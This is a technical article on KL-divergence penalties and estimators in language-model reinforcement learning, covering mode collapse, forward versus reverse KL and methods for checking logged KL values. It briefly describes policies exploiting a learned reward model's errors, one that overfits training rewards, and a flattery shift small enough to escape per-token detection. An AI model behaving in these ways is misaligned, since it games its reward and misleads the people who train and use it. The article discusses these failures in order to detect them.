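NVIDIA's researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in eight successive runs, with k3 and a β of 0.0001. They reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. The first run became unstable near its end, but scores improved again after a reset that left the other settings unchanged. The final model gained 14.7 per cent on maths and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. Because several later runs also changed the data, the reward or the number of samples, and every reset cleared the optimiser's internal state, the results don't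 show how much of the gain came from resetting the reference.

The researchers say the KL term can come to dominate the loss, which is surprising at such a small β. When k3 is used as the loss, the penalty on one token matches a reward one unit from average only if the token is about 10,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference. If the penalty did hold the model back, it must have acted through very rare spikes, or through many small pushes in one direction while the pushes from the reward cancelled each other out.

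They still keep a small penalty. They argue that recipes that drop it usually start from base models that haven't been fine-tuned, whereas theirs started from a model that could already reason and needed the penalty to keep training stable and maintain entropy.

### What recipes use in 2026

In 2026, whether a recipe uses a KL penalty depends largely on where the reward comes from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook from August, describes a reference penalty as typical when the reward is a learned model, because the policy may exploit that model's errors. Many recipes with rewards that a program can verify, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the penalty. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), an October recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, uses PPO with no KL term.

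Some work with verifiable rewards still uses the penalty. *Target Policy Optimization* uses a penalty coefficient of 0.001 for its language-model runs on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The training library open-instruct defaults to 0.05, as Lambert notes in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. He sees regularisation returning as models use more tools, but in the form of limits on drift from the sampling policy.

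### Exploration and stability

Stable training may require some loss of exploration. In TMax, a small penalty made collapse milder but lowered reward. However, Lambert attributes the instability in TMax, which grew in conversations of more than ten model turns and was absent below five, mainly to drift from the sampling policy. *Target Policy Optimization* credits its penalty on drift from the snapshot with limiting how far the policy moves from the data during repeated updates. A limit on each update can keep the policy close to the data without tying it to its starting model.

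To find which updates cause collapse, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100 per cent accuracy. Without any trust region, training collapsed. They then blocked only the updates that had lowered a token's probability by at least 0.5 in a poorly scoring response. This stabilised training, even though these were at most 0.5 per cent of all updates. When they raised the threshold to 0.8, training collapsed again.

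In that test, the harmful updates greatly reduced the probabilities of likely tokens, whereas useful exploration raises the probabilities of unlikely ones. Training could stay stable while the probabilities of unlikely tokens changed. But the test didn't require the model to discover anything new, so it can't show that exploration is safe in general.

Accepting less exploration is easiest to justify when the reward model is learned, because its scores are less reliable on responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. A high score on such a response may be wrong, and the penalty may be keeping the policy from learning a bad response.

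## How a collapse can leave the KL reading low

A KL penalty can discourage a useful new response and still let the policy abandon most of what the reference would have written. Suppose that after training the policy uses only a few response patterns, which together had 5 per cent of the probability under the reference. Suppose also that the responses within those patterns keep their relative probabilities. Every response the policy writes is 20 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. The reverse KL is ln 20, or 3.0 nats per response, which is 0.01 nats per token over 300 tokens. The forward KL is infinite, because the policy gives zero probability to responses that had 95 per cent of the probability under the reference.

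A softmax gives every response some probability, so in practice the forward KL is large but finite. The table assumes the policy leaves a total probability of one in a million on the responses it has dropped.

| Share of the reference's output that the policy keeps | Reverse KL, nats per response | Reverse KL, nats per token over 300 tokens | Forward KL, nats per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.002 | 6.2 |
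| 5% | 3.00 | 0.010 | 12.9 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.015 | 13.6 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.023 | 13.8 |

The reverse KL is the logarithm of the factor by which the policy has narrowed. Even when measured exactly, it is only ten times as large for a policy that has dropped 99.9 per cent of the reference's output as for one that has dropped half. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats in one experiment. A controller with that target would lower β for every policy in the table, because all their KLs are below 8 nats.

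### What the estimators add

For nearly every response that the 5 per cent policy writes, r is 0.05. On these responses k1 gives the correct 3.0 nats, but k3 gives 2.05, about a third too low. k3 also read low on nine draws out of ten in example A. The missing 0.95 would come from the dropped responses, for which both r and k3 are about 950,000. The policy writes about one of these per million responses, so a run with 1,000 responses per update samples one about every thousand updates. If the code also averages over 300 tokens, the plotted k3 is about 0.007.

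The penalty does little to reverse the narrowing once it has happened. If we treat the kept and dropped responses as two options, each with its own score, the reverse-KL gradient on the dropped option's score has a size of 0.74 when the policy gives that option a probability of 50 per cent, 0.075 at 1 per cent, and 0.00002 at one in a million. The gradient from the reward shrinks too, so a penalty can still balance a reward that favours the kept patterns. But if the dropped patterns would earn the same reward, only the penalty can bring them back, and its gradient is by then close to zero.

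With k3 as the loss, the average gradient on the dropped option is much larger, at 0.95, but nearly all of it comes from that one response in a million. On the other responses, the multiplier levels off, rising only from 0.95 when the policy has kept 5 per cent of the reference's output to 0.999 when it has kept 0.1 per cent. With k2, it rises from 3.0 to 6.9 over the same range.

### Validation collapse under a penalty

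*ARMOR* reports both directions of KL in a run whose performance broke down. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the DAPO recipe, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems, averaged over 32 responses per problem, peaked at 37.13 per cent at step 140. After that, the reward kept rising while the validation score fell. Both the reward and the validation test check the final answer, so the policy wasn't exploiting a faulty reward model. The researchers attribute the drop to solution patterns that earn reward on the training problems but don't carry over to new ones.

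They then resumed training from the best checkpoint, with that checkpoint as the reference, and added a k3 penalty to the loss. They tried four values of β:

| β | Validation accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| 0 | Falls as soon as training resumes |
| 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 | Improves briefly, then collapses |
| 1.0 | Stays stable, but stops improving |

After 100 further steps, a larger β had cut the reverse KL drastically but the forward KL much less, leaving the forward KL disproportionately high. At β = 1.0 the policy could hardly move, so the reverse KL was forced towards zero, where the two directions nearly agree. An engineer watching only the reverse KL would have concluded that β = 0.1 was restraining the policy well.

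When the researchers replaced k3 with k2, they saw the same pattern at every β. The two estimators have different errors, so an error specific to one can't easily explain a failure that occurs with both. This suggests that the problem is in the divergence itself.

However, this comparison doesn't show whether the failure came from the reverse KL's insensitivity, from the shortage of samples, or from both. On average, k3 as a loss follows the forward-KL gradient, which should have resisted the drop in coverage. But it includes an abandoned token only when the policy happens to sample it, and k2 depends on the policy's samples in the same way. Training with a forward KL computed over the full distributions would help separate the two causes, but the researchers didn't try it.

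Their remedy gives some evidence that lost coverage causes the breakdown. They removed the KL penalty and replaced one of the 16 responses to each prompt with a correct response from the reference. This stabilised training where the penalty had not. The full method also computes the clipping ratio from a mixture of policy and reference, which doesn't stabilise training by itself but raises the score that training can reach. After 200 more steps, accuracy was 43.04 per cent on AIME 2024 and had risen from 15.21 to 18.13 per cent on AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 gain is better evidence because the researchers chose their checkpoints by AIME 2024 score. The added responses also provide a correct example for every prompt, so preserved coverage may not explain all of the improvement.

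The method helped less with QAE, another training algorithm, which often doesn't use the added responses. With QAE, accuracy on general science and language tests fell slightly, and the forward KL was higher than in the DAPO runs. These results are consistent with the coverage explanation, but one pair of runs can't establish it.

### Does the objective prevent collapse or ask for it?

*ARMOR* says the KL penalty failed to prevent a collapse. Two other groups disagree about whether the penalised objective rules out collapse.

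Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL term prevents distribution collapse. They treat the reference as a Bayesian prior, or starting belief, and exp(R/β) as the evidence from the reward. The best policy is then the posterior, which combines the two, and maximising the regularised objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the policy to that posterior. Since the posterior is a reweighted version of the reference, they expect it to keep the reference's fluency and diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes this a formal guarantee. If the reference gives every action some probability, the best policy does too, so the paper concludes that it can't collapse.

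GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, start from the same formula and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They compare the probabilities of any two responses under the best policy, π*:

log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( R(y₁) − R(y₂) ) / β.

Suppose the reference gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, the better one becomes e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, a factor of more than 10⁴³. The worse response still has nonzero probability, as the formal guarantee requires, but no run would ever sample it.

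If the rewards are equal, the last term disappears and the two responses keep the odds they had under the reference, whatever the value of β. This is usually the case when a program gives 1 to every correct answer. A correct method that the reference uses a hundred times less often than another then stays a hundred times less likely.

When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, only one value of β makes them equally likely under the best policy. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, the rewards are 0.75 and 1.0 and the reference's log-probabilities are −4.05 and −5.95, so that value is 0.25 / 1.90, or about 0.13. The common response is more likely when β is above this value, and the rarer, higher-reward response is more likely when β is below it. In their trained policy, the more likely response changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted.

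Switching to a forward-KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. Responses with equal rewards still keep their reference odds. If the only options are the two equally likely responses whose rewards differ by 0.1, the forward-KL optimum at β = 0.001 favours the better one by about 200 to 1. That is far less extreme than the 10⁴³ to 1 under reverse KL, but the other response still gets only about half a per cent of the probability.

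The two groups agree on the mathematics but assume different values of β and define collapse differently. Korbak and colleagues worry about a policy that gives only top-scoring responses, while GX-Chen and colleagues have a stricter requirement, that every high-reward response should have a high probability. Korbak and colleagues' derivation also sets β to 1, where a reward difference of 0.1 changes the odds by only about 10 per cent. At β = 0.001, the posterior is close to the collapsed optimum that the penalty was supposed to rule out. Lambert points out that reinforcement learning is equivalent to matching such a target only when the penalty is on, so the Bayesian argument doesn't apply to the many recipes with β = 0. For training with small penalties and verifiable rewards, GX-Chen and colleagues' assumptions are more realistic.

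*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward pushes the policy towards collapse, and that the KL term only opposes this push. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome, so that probabilities end up proportional to rewards. The KL term would then only control how closely the policy follows the reference.

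Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to reach the right one. GX-Chen and colleagues' theory concerns the target, but one of their experiments probably shows both failures. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already preferred.

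The formula predicts that the policy keeps the base model's odds, so it predicts a single answer only if those odds were already extreme. It never predicts a policy that prefers 2, yet some runs evidently settled on 2. Sampling noise is a likely explanation. Equal rewards favour neither answer on average, so noise can push the policy towards one of them, and an answer that no longer appears in the samples can't earn any reward. If so, the rarer answer vanished because of the training process, although the target distribution does explain why nothing encouraged it.

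GX-Chen and colleagues correct the target by adjusting the reward. Among the responses in a batch that score above a threshold, they pick the one most probable under the reference, z. Every other good response y then gets the reward

R(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ),

which offsets the reference's preference and makes all good responses equally likely under the best policy. In the integer task, many runs learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often. A test on open-ended chat prompts with Qwen3-1.7B was less decisive. The average number of functionally distinct answers rose from 3.96 with GRPO to 4.14 with the reverse KL and 4.62 with the forward KL, with standard errors of about 0.25, but a measure of semantic diversity didn't improve.

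### Collapse confined to the answer

A policy can also keep its reasoning close to the reference and collapse only in the last few tokens. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, where they trained models on maths problems without using the correct answers. The policy wrote eight responses to each question and was rewarded for those whose final answer matched the most common one. Accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. By then the model was giving the same final answer throughout a batch, and even across batches.

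Training with this majority-vote reward ended with near-zero accuracy and a low KL in runs extended to ten passes over the data. Ye and colleagues measured the KL separately for answer tokens and reasoning tokens, and found that it rose sharply on the answer and much more slowly on the reasoning. Some collapses are easier to see in the KL, which spiked when a policy rewarded for its own confidence fell into repetition.

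The penalty on the answer is small because the answer is short. Suppose a 1,000-token response ends in a one-token answer that the reference model gives a probability of 0.001. If the reasoning is unchanged, k3 is 5.9 for that token and zero for the rest. At the β of 0.005 that Ye and colleagues used, the summed penalty is 0.03, compared with a reward of 1 for agreeing with the majority. The mean k3 over the response is 0.006 nats per token.

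Ye and colleagues argue that the penalty therefore steers the collapse towards the answer, since repeating one line of reasoning would add to the penalty at many more tokens. This doesn't quite follow, because the policy could also select reasoning that already leads to the favoured answer. If 1 per cent of the reference's reasoning makes that answer certain and the rest gives it a probability of 0.001, selecting only that 1 per cent produces a reverse KL of about 4.6 nats, while forcing the answer onto unchanged reasoning produces about 6.8.

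Another part of their analysis explains the collapse better. All questions share the model's output layer, so an update that makes an answer more likely on one question tends to make it more likely on every question. The answer then wins more votes and receives more reward. Once all eight responses agree, their rewards are identical and GRPO's relative scores are zero, so the reward no longer changes the policy.

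Blocking the gradient on the answer tokens prevented the collapse. The policy could then increase its reward only by changing its reasoning, and the KL stayed low on the answer and under control elsewhere. Letting a quarter of the reward gradient through also kept training stable, but half caused a gradual decline and three-quarters a rapid collapse. The block also removes the KL penalty from the answer tokens, so the penalty can't have kept them stable. These results apply mainly to rewards based on agreement, because a policy that gives every question the same answer loses most of its reward when a program checks its answers against the correct ones.

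### Collapse or wanted concentration

A policy that keeps only 5 per cent of the reference's output may be doing what it should. If the reference solves a problem 5 per cent of the time and every correct response earns a reward of 1, the best policy for a very small β keeps the correct responses in their original proportions and drops the rest. Its reverse KL is 3.0 nats, and would be the same if the 5 per cent it kept shared some arbitrary habit instead of being correct.

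In the next example, the reference model solves a problem 9 per cent of the time by method A and 1 per cent of the time by method B. It gives one particular wrong answer 30 per cent of the time and various other wrong answers the remaining 60 per cent.

| Trained policy | Accuracy | Reverse KL, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the common wrong answer | 0% | 1.20 |
| Uses A 90% of the time and B 10% | 100% | 2.30 |
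| Always uses A | 100% | 2.41 |
| Uses A and B equally | 100% | 2.81 |
| Always uses B | 100% | 4.61 |

The policy that is always wrong has the lowest KL. The policy that always uses A has a lower KL than the one that uses both methods equally, although it has lost a correct method. Forward KL doesn't clearly separate the second and third policies in the table either. If each leaves a probability of one in a million for what it drops, their forward KLs are 12.1 and 12.3 nats, and nearly all of each value comes from the wrong answers that both policies correctly dropped.

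Whether losing method B is harmful depends on how people will use the model. Korbak and colleagues concede that in translation or summarisation one might want only the single best output. They add that a full distribution still lets people measure the model's uncertainty, and that methods which combine several samples often give better answers than the single most likely one. Continued training also needs variety, because the policy can learn only from responses it still produces.

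Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is correct, can reveal such a loss. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems 30 per cent of the time. Its pass@1 is 30 per cent and its pass@16 is 99.7 per cent. If training leaves it always solving 50 of the problems and never solving the other 50, both figures become 50 per cent. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write that training with verifiable rewards frequently raises pass@1 while lowering pass@k, often with a loss of earlier skills.

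Collapse is clear in Ye and colleagues' test-time training runs, which trained models on unlabelled test problems with the majority-vote reward. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy rose from 4.38 to 15.62 per cent while its pass@16 fell from 30 to 20 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average barely changed, from 6.88 to 6.67 per cent, but its pass@16 fell from 23.33 to 6.67 per cent. After training, the Llama model solved two of the 30 problems on every attempt and the other 28 on none, which is why its final average and pass@16 are equal.

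In *ARMOR*, by contrast, average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 5.9 percentage points and pass@16 by 0.8. Most of the accuracy gain came from the model more reliably solving problems it could already solve occasionally, and it didn't lose the ability to solve others.

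## Checking against the full next-token distributions

Each of the three common estimators replaces a sum over the vocabulary with a value computed from one sampled token. The most direct way to check whether the logged KL is accurate is to compute the full sum at a few thousand positions.

### The exact sum on a small set of contexts

An engineer can save a small part of a training batch, along with the checkpoint that wrote the responses and the per-token estimates that went into the log. The policy checkpoint and the reference then process the saved text again. At each position t in the responses, the code computes

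KLₜ = Σ π(v) · log( π(v) / π_ref(v) ),

where v runs over the whole vocabulary and both probabilities depend on the text before t. The average of these values should match the average of the logged estimates.

Suppose the saved part has 64 responses of 512 tokens, or 32,768 positions, and the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens. At four bytes per number, the full distributions take 19.7 gigabytes per model. *OPRD* (2026), a paper on distillation (training a student model to imitate a teacher), calls this kind of storage infeasible for long texts. But each position's sum is independent of the others, so code can compute the exact sums for 1,024 positions at a time, using 0.6 gigabytes per model, and keep one number per position. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a distillation system that works in chunks like this during training and takes about as long as its sampled-token version.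 *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) also splits the vocabulary into pieces and keeps running totals, which gives the exact sum without ever holding the full distribution in memory.

An engineer can also use the full distributions to compute the mean and variance of k1, k2 or k3 at each position, including the effect of any cap in the code. This makes it possible to find a bias like k2's in example A (where the policy narrowed onto one of four tokens) without drawing any samples.

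We can use the variances to estimate how large a gap chance could produce. The difference between a sampled estimate and its mean at that position averages zero whatever tokens came before, so these differences are uncorrelated, even within one response, and their variances add. If all 32,768 positions matched example A, the standard error would be 0.0035 for k1 and 0.0088 for k3. Unlike a variance calculated from the samples, a variance calculated from the full distributions accounts for rare tokens missing from the batch.

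If the logged average is many standard errors from the computed mean, the problem is in the samples or the averaging, such as stale responses, top-p sampling or a missing mask. If the computed mean differs from the exact KL, the formula or its cap introduces bias. If all the values agree, the code is estimating the KL correctly, and the KL itself is insensitive to any change that doesn't show up in the estimate.

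### The Rao-Blackwellised estimator

Amini and colleagues use the exact sum to estimate the KL over whole responses. They sample M responses from the policy, compute KLₜ at every position, add the values within each response and average the totals:

(1/M) Σₘ Σₜ KLₜ.

Using the full next-token distributions removes the randomness from sampling the next token, but the contexts are still random. In statistics, replacing a random quantity with its average given part of the information, here the context, is called Rao-Blackwellisation.

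Replacing each sampled log-ratio with KLₜ, the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions in that context, keeps the estimator unbiased because the log-ratio averages exactly KLₜ there. The estimate also can't be negative, since every KLₜ is zero or more. The extra computation is modest because the model already computes a score for every token in the vocabulary to sample one.

Replacing the sampled log-ratio with the exact sum can't increase the variance at any single position. The sampled log-ratio varies both because KLₜ differs between contexts and because the log-ratio differs between tokens within a context, and the exact sum removes the second source of variance. Amini and colleagues claim the same guarantee for whole responses, but *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives a counterexample with two models that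 write only two tokens.

The following pair of models reproduces its numbers. The policy picks its first token, a or b, with equal probability, while the reference gives a 0.25 and b 0.75. After a, the two models have the same next-token probabilities. After b, the policy always writes one particular token, to which the reference gives a probability of one third. Every response is therefore exactly twice as probable under the policy, so k1 is always log 2, or 0.693. The Rao-Blackwellised estimate is 0.144 after a and 1.242 after b. Its average is correct, but it varies between responses, which k1 does not. In k1, a low log-ratio at the first position is always offset by a high one at the second. The Rao-Blackwellised estimate replaces the first log-ratio with its average over a and b, so it no longer offsets the second.

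In practice the estimator usually helps. In the film-review experiment by Amini and colleagues, its standard deviation was about a third lower than k1's, so it needs about half as many responses to match k1's precision. *Estimating Great Expectations* reproduced the reduction and lowered the standard deviation a further 7 per cent by tuning how much of the correction to apply.

The exact sum doesn't remove the noise that comes from sampling which contexts the policy reaches. Suppose the policy solves a problem by one of two methods, each in half of its responses. With the first method it matches the reference, and with the second the KL adds up to 10 nats over the response. The estimate from a single response is then either 0 or 10 nats, and it takes 2,500 responses to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.1 nats.

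Amini and colleagues also used the estimator in training, in a form that includes both terms of the gradient. Reward and KL varied widely across five runs with k1, and much less across five runs with the Rao-Blackwellised version. They also trained 18 models with each method at β between 0.01 and 0.1 and looked for those that no other model beat on both reward and KL. The Rao-Blackwellised method produced 76 per cent of these, and 95 per cent of those with a KL below 5. The task was short and used a GPT-2 model, so the result may not carry over to long reasoning.

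Inserting the exact sum into PPO code without other changes can bias the KL estimate. For each sample, common PPO implementations multiply log(π_old/π_ref) by the importance weight π/π_old, where π is the current policy and π_old is the policy that generated the samples. Replacing that log-ratio with a sum weighted by π_old's probabilities gives a biased result, because the next token should be averaged under π. To estimate the current KL from old samples, the code should compute the sum with π's probabilities. The importance weight then only has to correct for the context having been sampled from π_old.

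### Keeping only the most likely tokens

For the reverse KL, the top-k estimator of Zhang and Ba adds up the terms for the policy's k most likely tokens. It then draws one extra token z from the remaining tokens, in proportion to the policy's probabilities, and adds

(total probability of the remaining tokens) · log( π(z) / π_ref(z) ).

On average, this tail correction equals the part of the sum outside the top k, so the estimate is unbiased for any k. For the forward KL, the code takes both the top k and the extra token from the reference.

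Other methods drop the remaining tokens or merge them. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats them as a single token whose probability is their total. Here are the results for example A with k = 2:

| Treatment of the remaining tokens | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum over all four tokens | 0.380 | 0.608 |
| Dropped | 0.423 | 0.103 |
| Merged into one | 0.377 | 0.563 |
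| One extra sample (mean ± standard deviation) | 0.380 ± 0.008 | 0.608 ± 0.16 |

k1 has a standard deviation of 0.63 on the same example, so even k = 2 removes nearly all of the noise from the reverse KL. Drawing a separate token z matters. If the code used the response's own token for the tail instead, the correction would be zero 98 per cent of the time and large otherwise, and the standard deviation would be 0.31. Merging always gives a value at or below the true one. Qi and colleagues prove this for total variation (defined below), and it holds for KL too.

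Dropping the tail causes a much larger error in the forward KL than in the reverse KL. The top two tokens have 98 per cent of the policy's probability but only 80 per cent of the reference's, and most of the forward KL comes from the other 20 per cent. In a training run by Qi and colleagues, tokens outside the top 20 had 0.6 per cent of the policy's probability at first and about 0.1 per cent after the policy sharpened. A small remainder under the policy is weak evidence about the forward KL, because the remainder also shrinks when the policy stops giving probability to some tokens, so the remainder should be checked under the reference instead. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) did this check for a teacher model and found that keeping 16 tokens preserved most of the probability and used 144 mebibytes per batch.

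Training results differ on whether the tail matters. In Zhang and Ba's search experiments with k = 32, leaving out the tail correction lowered the average accuracy with the forward KL by only 0.1 percentage points. They advise including it when k is small, and consider it optional when k is large because the extra sample adds noise. In *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, removing the merged tail hurt performance, even though the tail contributed little to the KL's value. When Xu and colleagues kept only the teacher's most likely tokens and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one, the reward fell early in training and overlong responses became more repetitive. Rescaling gives every other token zero probability under the teacher, so the reverse KL is infinite unless the code replaces the zeros with a small number. Xu and colleagues also suspect that excessive penalties on those tokens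 caused the problems.

For a check on a few thousand positions, summing over the full vocabulary is practical and avoids having to decide how to treat tokens outside the top k. The top-k sum is more useful as a training loss or for logging at every step.

### Measures of token distribution shift

With both full distributions available, several other comparisons take almost no extra computation. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |π − π_ref|, and runs from 0 to 1. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists an equivalent definition, the probability that two tokens, one drawn from each model, differ when the draws are paired to match as often as possible. Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the KL from each distribution to the midpoint between them, and never exceeds log 2, or 0.693. The simplest comparisons are whether the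 two models have the same most likely token and how the reference ranks the policy's most likely token.

| Measure | Example A (narrows) | Example B (adopts a new token) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.380 | 0.882 |
| Forward KL | 0.608 | 0.217 |
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.107 | 0.072 |
| Same top token | Yes | Yes |
| Reference's rank for the policy's top token | 1 | 1 |

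The forward KL and total variation are larger for example A, and the reverse KL is larger for example B. The policy and the reference have the same top token in both examples, although in A their draws must differ at least 40 per cent of the time.

Total variation measures how much probability has moved, so it barely changes when a rare token becomes rarer. If the policy's probability for the fourth token in example A falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, total variation rises from 0.400 to 0.401, while the forward KL rises from 0.608 to 0.723. None of these measures replaces the others. The forward KL is the most useful for detecting abandoned tokens, and total variation shows how often the two models would write something different.

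### Which tokens reinforcement learning shifts

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared base models with versions tuned to follow instructions. At each position, it looked up the base model's rank for the tuned model's most likely token. It called the position unshifted at rank 1, marginal at rank 2 or 3, and shifted beyond that. According to the summary in *Nudging* (2024), only a small set of positions shifted significantly. *Nudging* adds that the two models disagree more often where the base model is less certain.

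Those tuned models had been through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the comparison couldn't separate their effects. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same categories to each method and found that GRPO changed the base distribution much less than supervised fine-tuning did. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on maths mainly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", whereas supervised fine-tuning also shifted many words unrelated to the task.

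In the most detailed study, *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained with DAPO and with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe. On the trained models' own responses to AIME 2024 problems, the Jensen-Shannon divergence was close to zero at more than 83 per cent of positions for DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at more than 98 per cent for SimpleRL. The average divergence was highest near the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end.

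The team then tested whether the shifted positions mattered by generating text with the base model but drawing the next token from the trained model wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. With SimpleRL, changing about 38 tokens per response, under 4 per cent, raised accuracy from 8 per cent to the trained model's 25 per cent. Conversely, putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained model's responses brought accuracy back down to 8 per cent. With DAPO, which had improved the model more, the same two tests took about 280 and 173 tokens. The base model's substitutes were mostly plausible, but they led to faulty reasoning.

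These results are a strong reason to log the largest per-token values as well as the mean. They also show that comparing token ranks can miss changes in the distribution. At about 30 per cent of positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's top token was already the base model's top token, as in example A. It was among the base model's top three at more than 80 per cent of these positions for DAPO and more than 90 per cent for SimpleRL. The 2023 categories would label most of these positions unshifted or marginal.

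### Contexts from the reference's own responses

*Sparse but Critical* measured divergence only on text written by the trained models. Such text shows which outputs became more likely during training, but outputs that became rare seldom appear in it.

Full distributions help a little here because they show the policy's low probability for an abandoned option at the token where that option would begin. Suppose the reference starts with each of two methods half of the time, and the policy now starts with the second only once in a thousand. The forward KL at that opening token is 2.8 nats, even if no sampled response uses the second method. But those samples can't show whether the policy could still complete a response with the second method if a user asked for it. Testing that requires running the policy on text that uses the second method, which the reference still generates.

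The forward KL over whole responses is defined on exactly these contexts. Swapping the two models in the chain rule gives

KL(π_ref‖π) = E[ Σₜ KL( π_ref(· | context at t) ‖ π(· | context at t) ) ],

where the average is over responses that the reference writes. An engineer can measure it as follows:

1. Before training, sample several responses from the reference to each of a fixed set of prompts, at temperature 1 and without top-p. Store them for the whole run.
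2. At each checkpoint, have both models process the stored prompts and responses. The policy doesn't generate anything.
3. At every response position, compute Σ π_ref(v) · log( π_ref(v) / π(v) ) over the vocabulary, in chunks.
4. Add the values within each response, then average over responses. The scatter between responses gives the standard error.
5. Keep the largest per-token values, and note which stored responses were correct if a program can check them.

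A version that needs less computation uses only the stored tokens and averages log π_ref(y) − log π(y). Since log π_ref(y) is fixed, the average rises exactly when the policy's likelihood of the stored text falls. Xu and colleagues use the same relation to note that supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's responses minimises the forward KL.

The earlier policy kept only 5 per cent of the reference's output, so 95 per cent of the stored responses are ones it has abandoned and almost never samples. A hundred stored responses are enough to measure its forward KL of 12.9 nats with a standard error of about 0.4, even with the version that takes less compute. This measurement should also detect the gap between forward and reverse KL that *ARMOR* reported.

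A high forward KL can also mean that the policy has rightly dropped wrong answers. In the earlier problem with two correct methods, the policy that kept both in the reference's proportions and the policy that always used A had almost the same forward KL. If we average the log-ratio over only the correct stored responses, the value is −2.3 for the policy that kept both methods and −0.8 for the one that always used A, provided it spreads its remaining one in a million over the dropped responses in their original proportions. The gap is now 1.5 nats, and the loss of method B is easier to see. (These averages are not KL divergences, so they can be negative.)

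A full check needs contexts from both stored responses and the policy's own responses, because stored responses rarely contain a habit the policy has newly learned, such as the new token in example B.

### What an exact sum can miss

The exact sum and the logged estimate usually rely on the same model outputs, so they can agree and both be wrong. If a configuration file names a later checkpoint as the reference, both values measure drift from the wrong model. An incorrect prompt format changes every context for both calculations. Both values can also be wrong if the code divides both models' scores by the sampling temperature before computing probabilities. In the earlier two-token example, where the true KL was 0.193, doing this with a temperature of 0.5 gives an exact sum of 0.469, and k1 on samples drawn at that temperature also averages 0.469.

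Comparing the reference model with itself should give a KL of zero at every position. A nonzero result reveals some faults, such as a mismatch between two engines, but this check wouldn't catch the wrong checkpoint or the temperature error. To catch those, an engineer needs to score a few responses with a separate, simpler program that loads the original model directly.

The full next-token distributions also can't distinguish a steady change of tone from unrelated changes of wording. Suppose a policy becomes more flattering by raising the probability of the warmer of two wordings from 0.50 to 0.55 at each of 500 positions. The KL at each position is 0.005 nats, total variation is 0.05 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.001, so any search for shifted tokens would miss all of them. The total KL over the response is 2.5 nats, which is clearly above zero, but 500 unrelated changes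 of the same size would give the same total.

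## Checking with reference log-probability and entropy

A KL total is the difference between two averages, and training code can log each separately. The two averages often show which way the policy has moved, which the KL alone doesn't.

### Splitting the KL in two

The log of a ratio is a difference of logs, so

KL(π‖π_ref) = −E[ log π_ref(y) ] − H(π),

where E is an average over the policy's own responses and H(π) = −E[ log π(y) ] is the policy's entropy. The average E[ log π_ref(y) ] is the reference log-probability. It is never positive, and it gets closer to zero as the policy's responses become more probable under the reference. For the reference's own responses it equals minus the reference's entropy, which makes the KL zero.

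The reference in example A gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The table compares the policy that narrowed onto the first token with a made-up policy that gives every token 0.25. All figures are calculated from the definitions.

| | Reference | Narrowed policy | Uniform policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference log-probability | −1.142 | −0.759 | −1.697 |
| Entropy | 1.142 | 0.379 | 1.386 |
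| KL(π‖π_ref) | 0 | 0.380 | 0.311 |

The narrowed policy has lost two-thirds of the reference's entropy and the uniform policy has gained some, yet their KLs are close. If a run went from the uniform policy to the narrowed one, its entropy would fall by 1.01 nats and its reference log-probability would rise by 0.94, so its KL would rise by only 0.07.

The penalty can't tell these changes apart either. It multiplies both parts by the same β, so a policy that loses a nat of entropy and gains a nat of reference log-probability pays nothing extra. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each part its own coefficient and maximise

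E[ R(x, y) ] + α · H(π) + β · E[ log π_ref(y) ].

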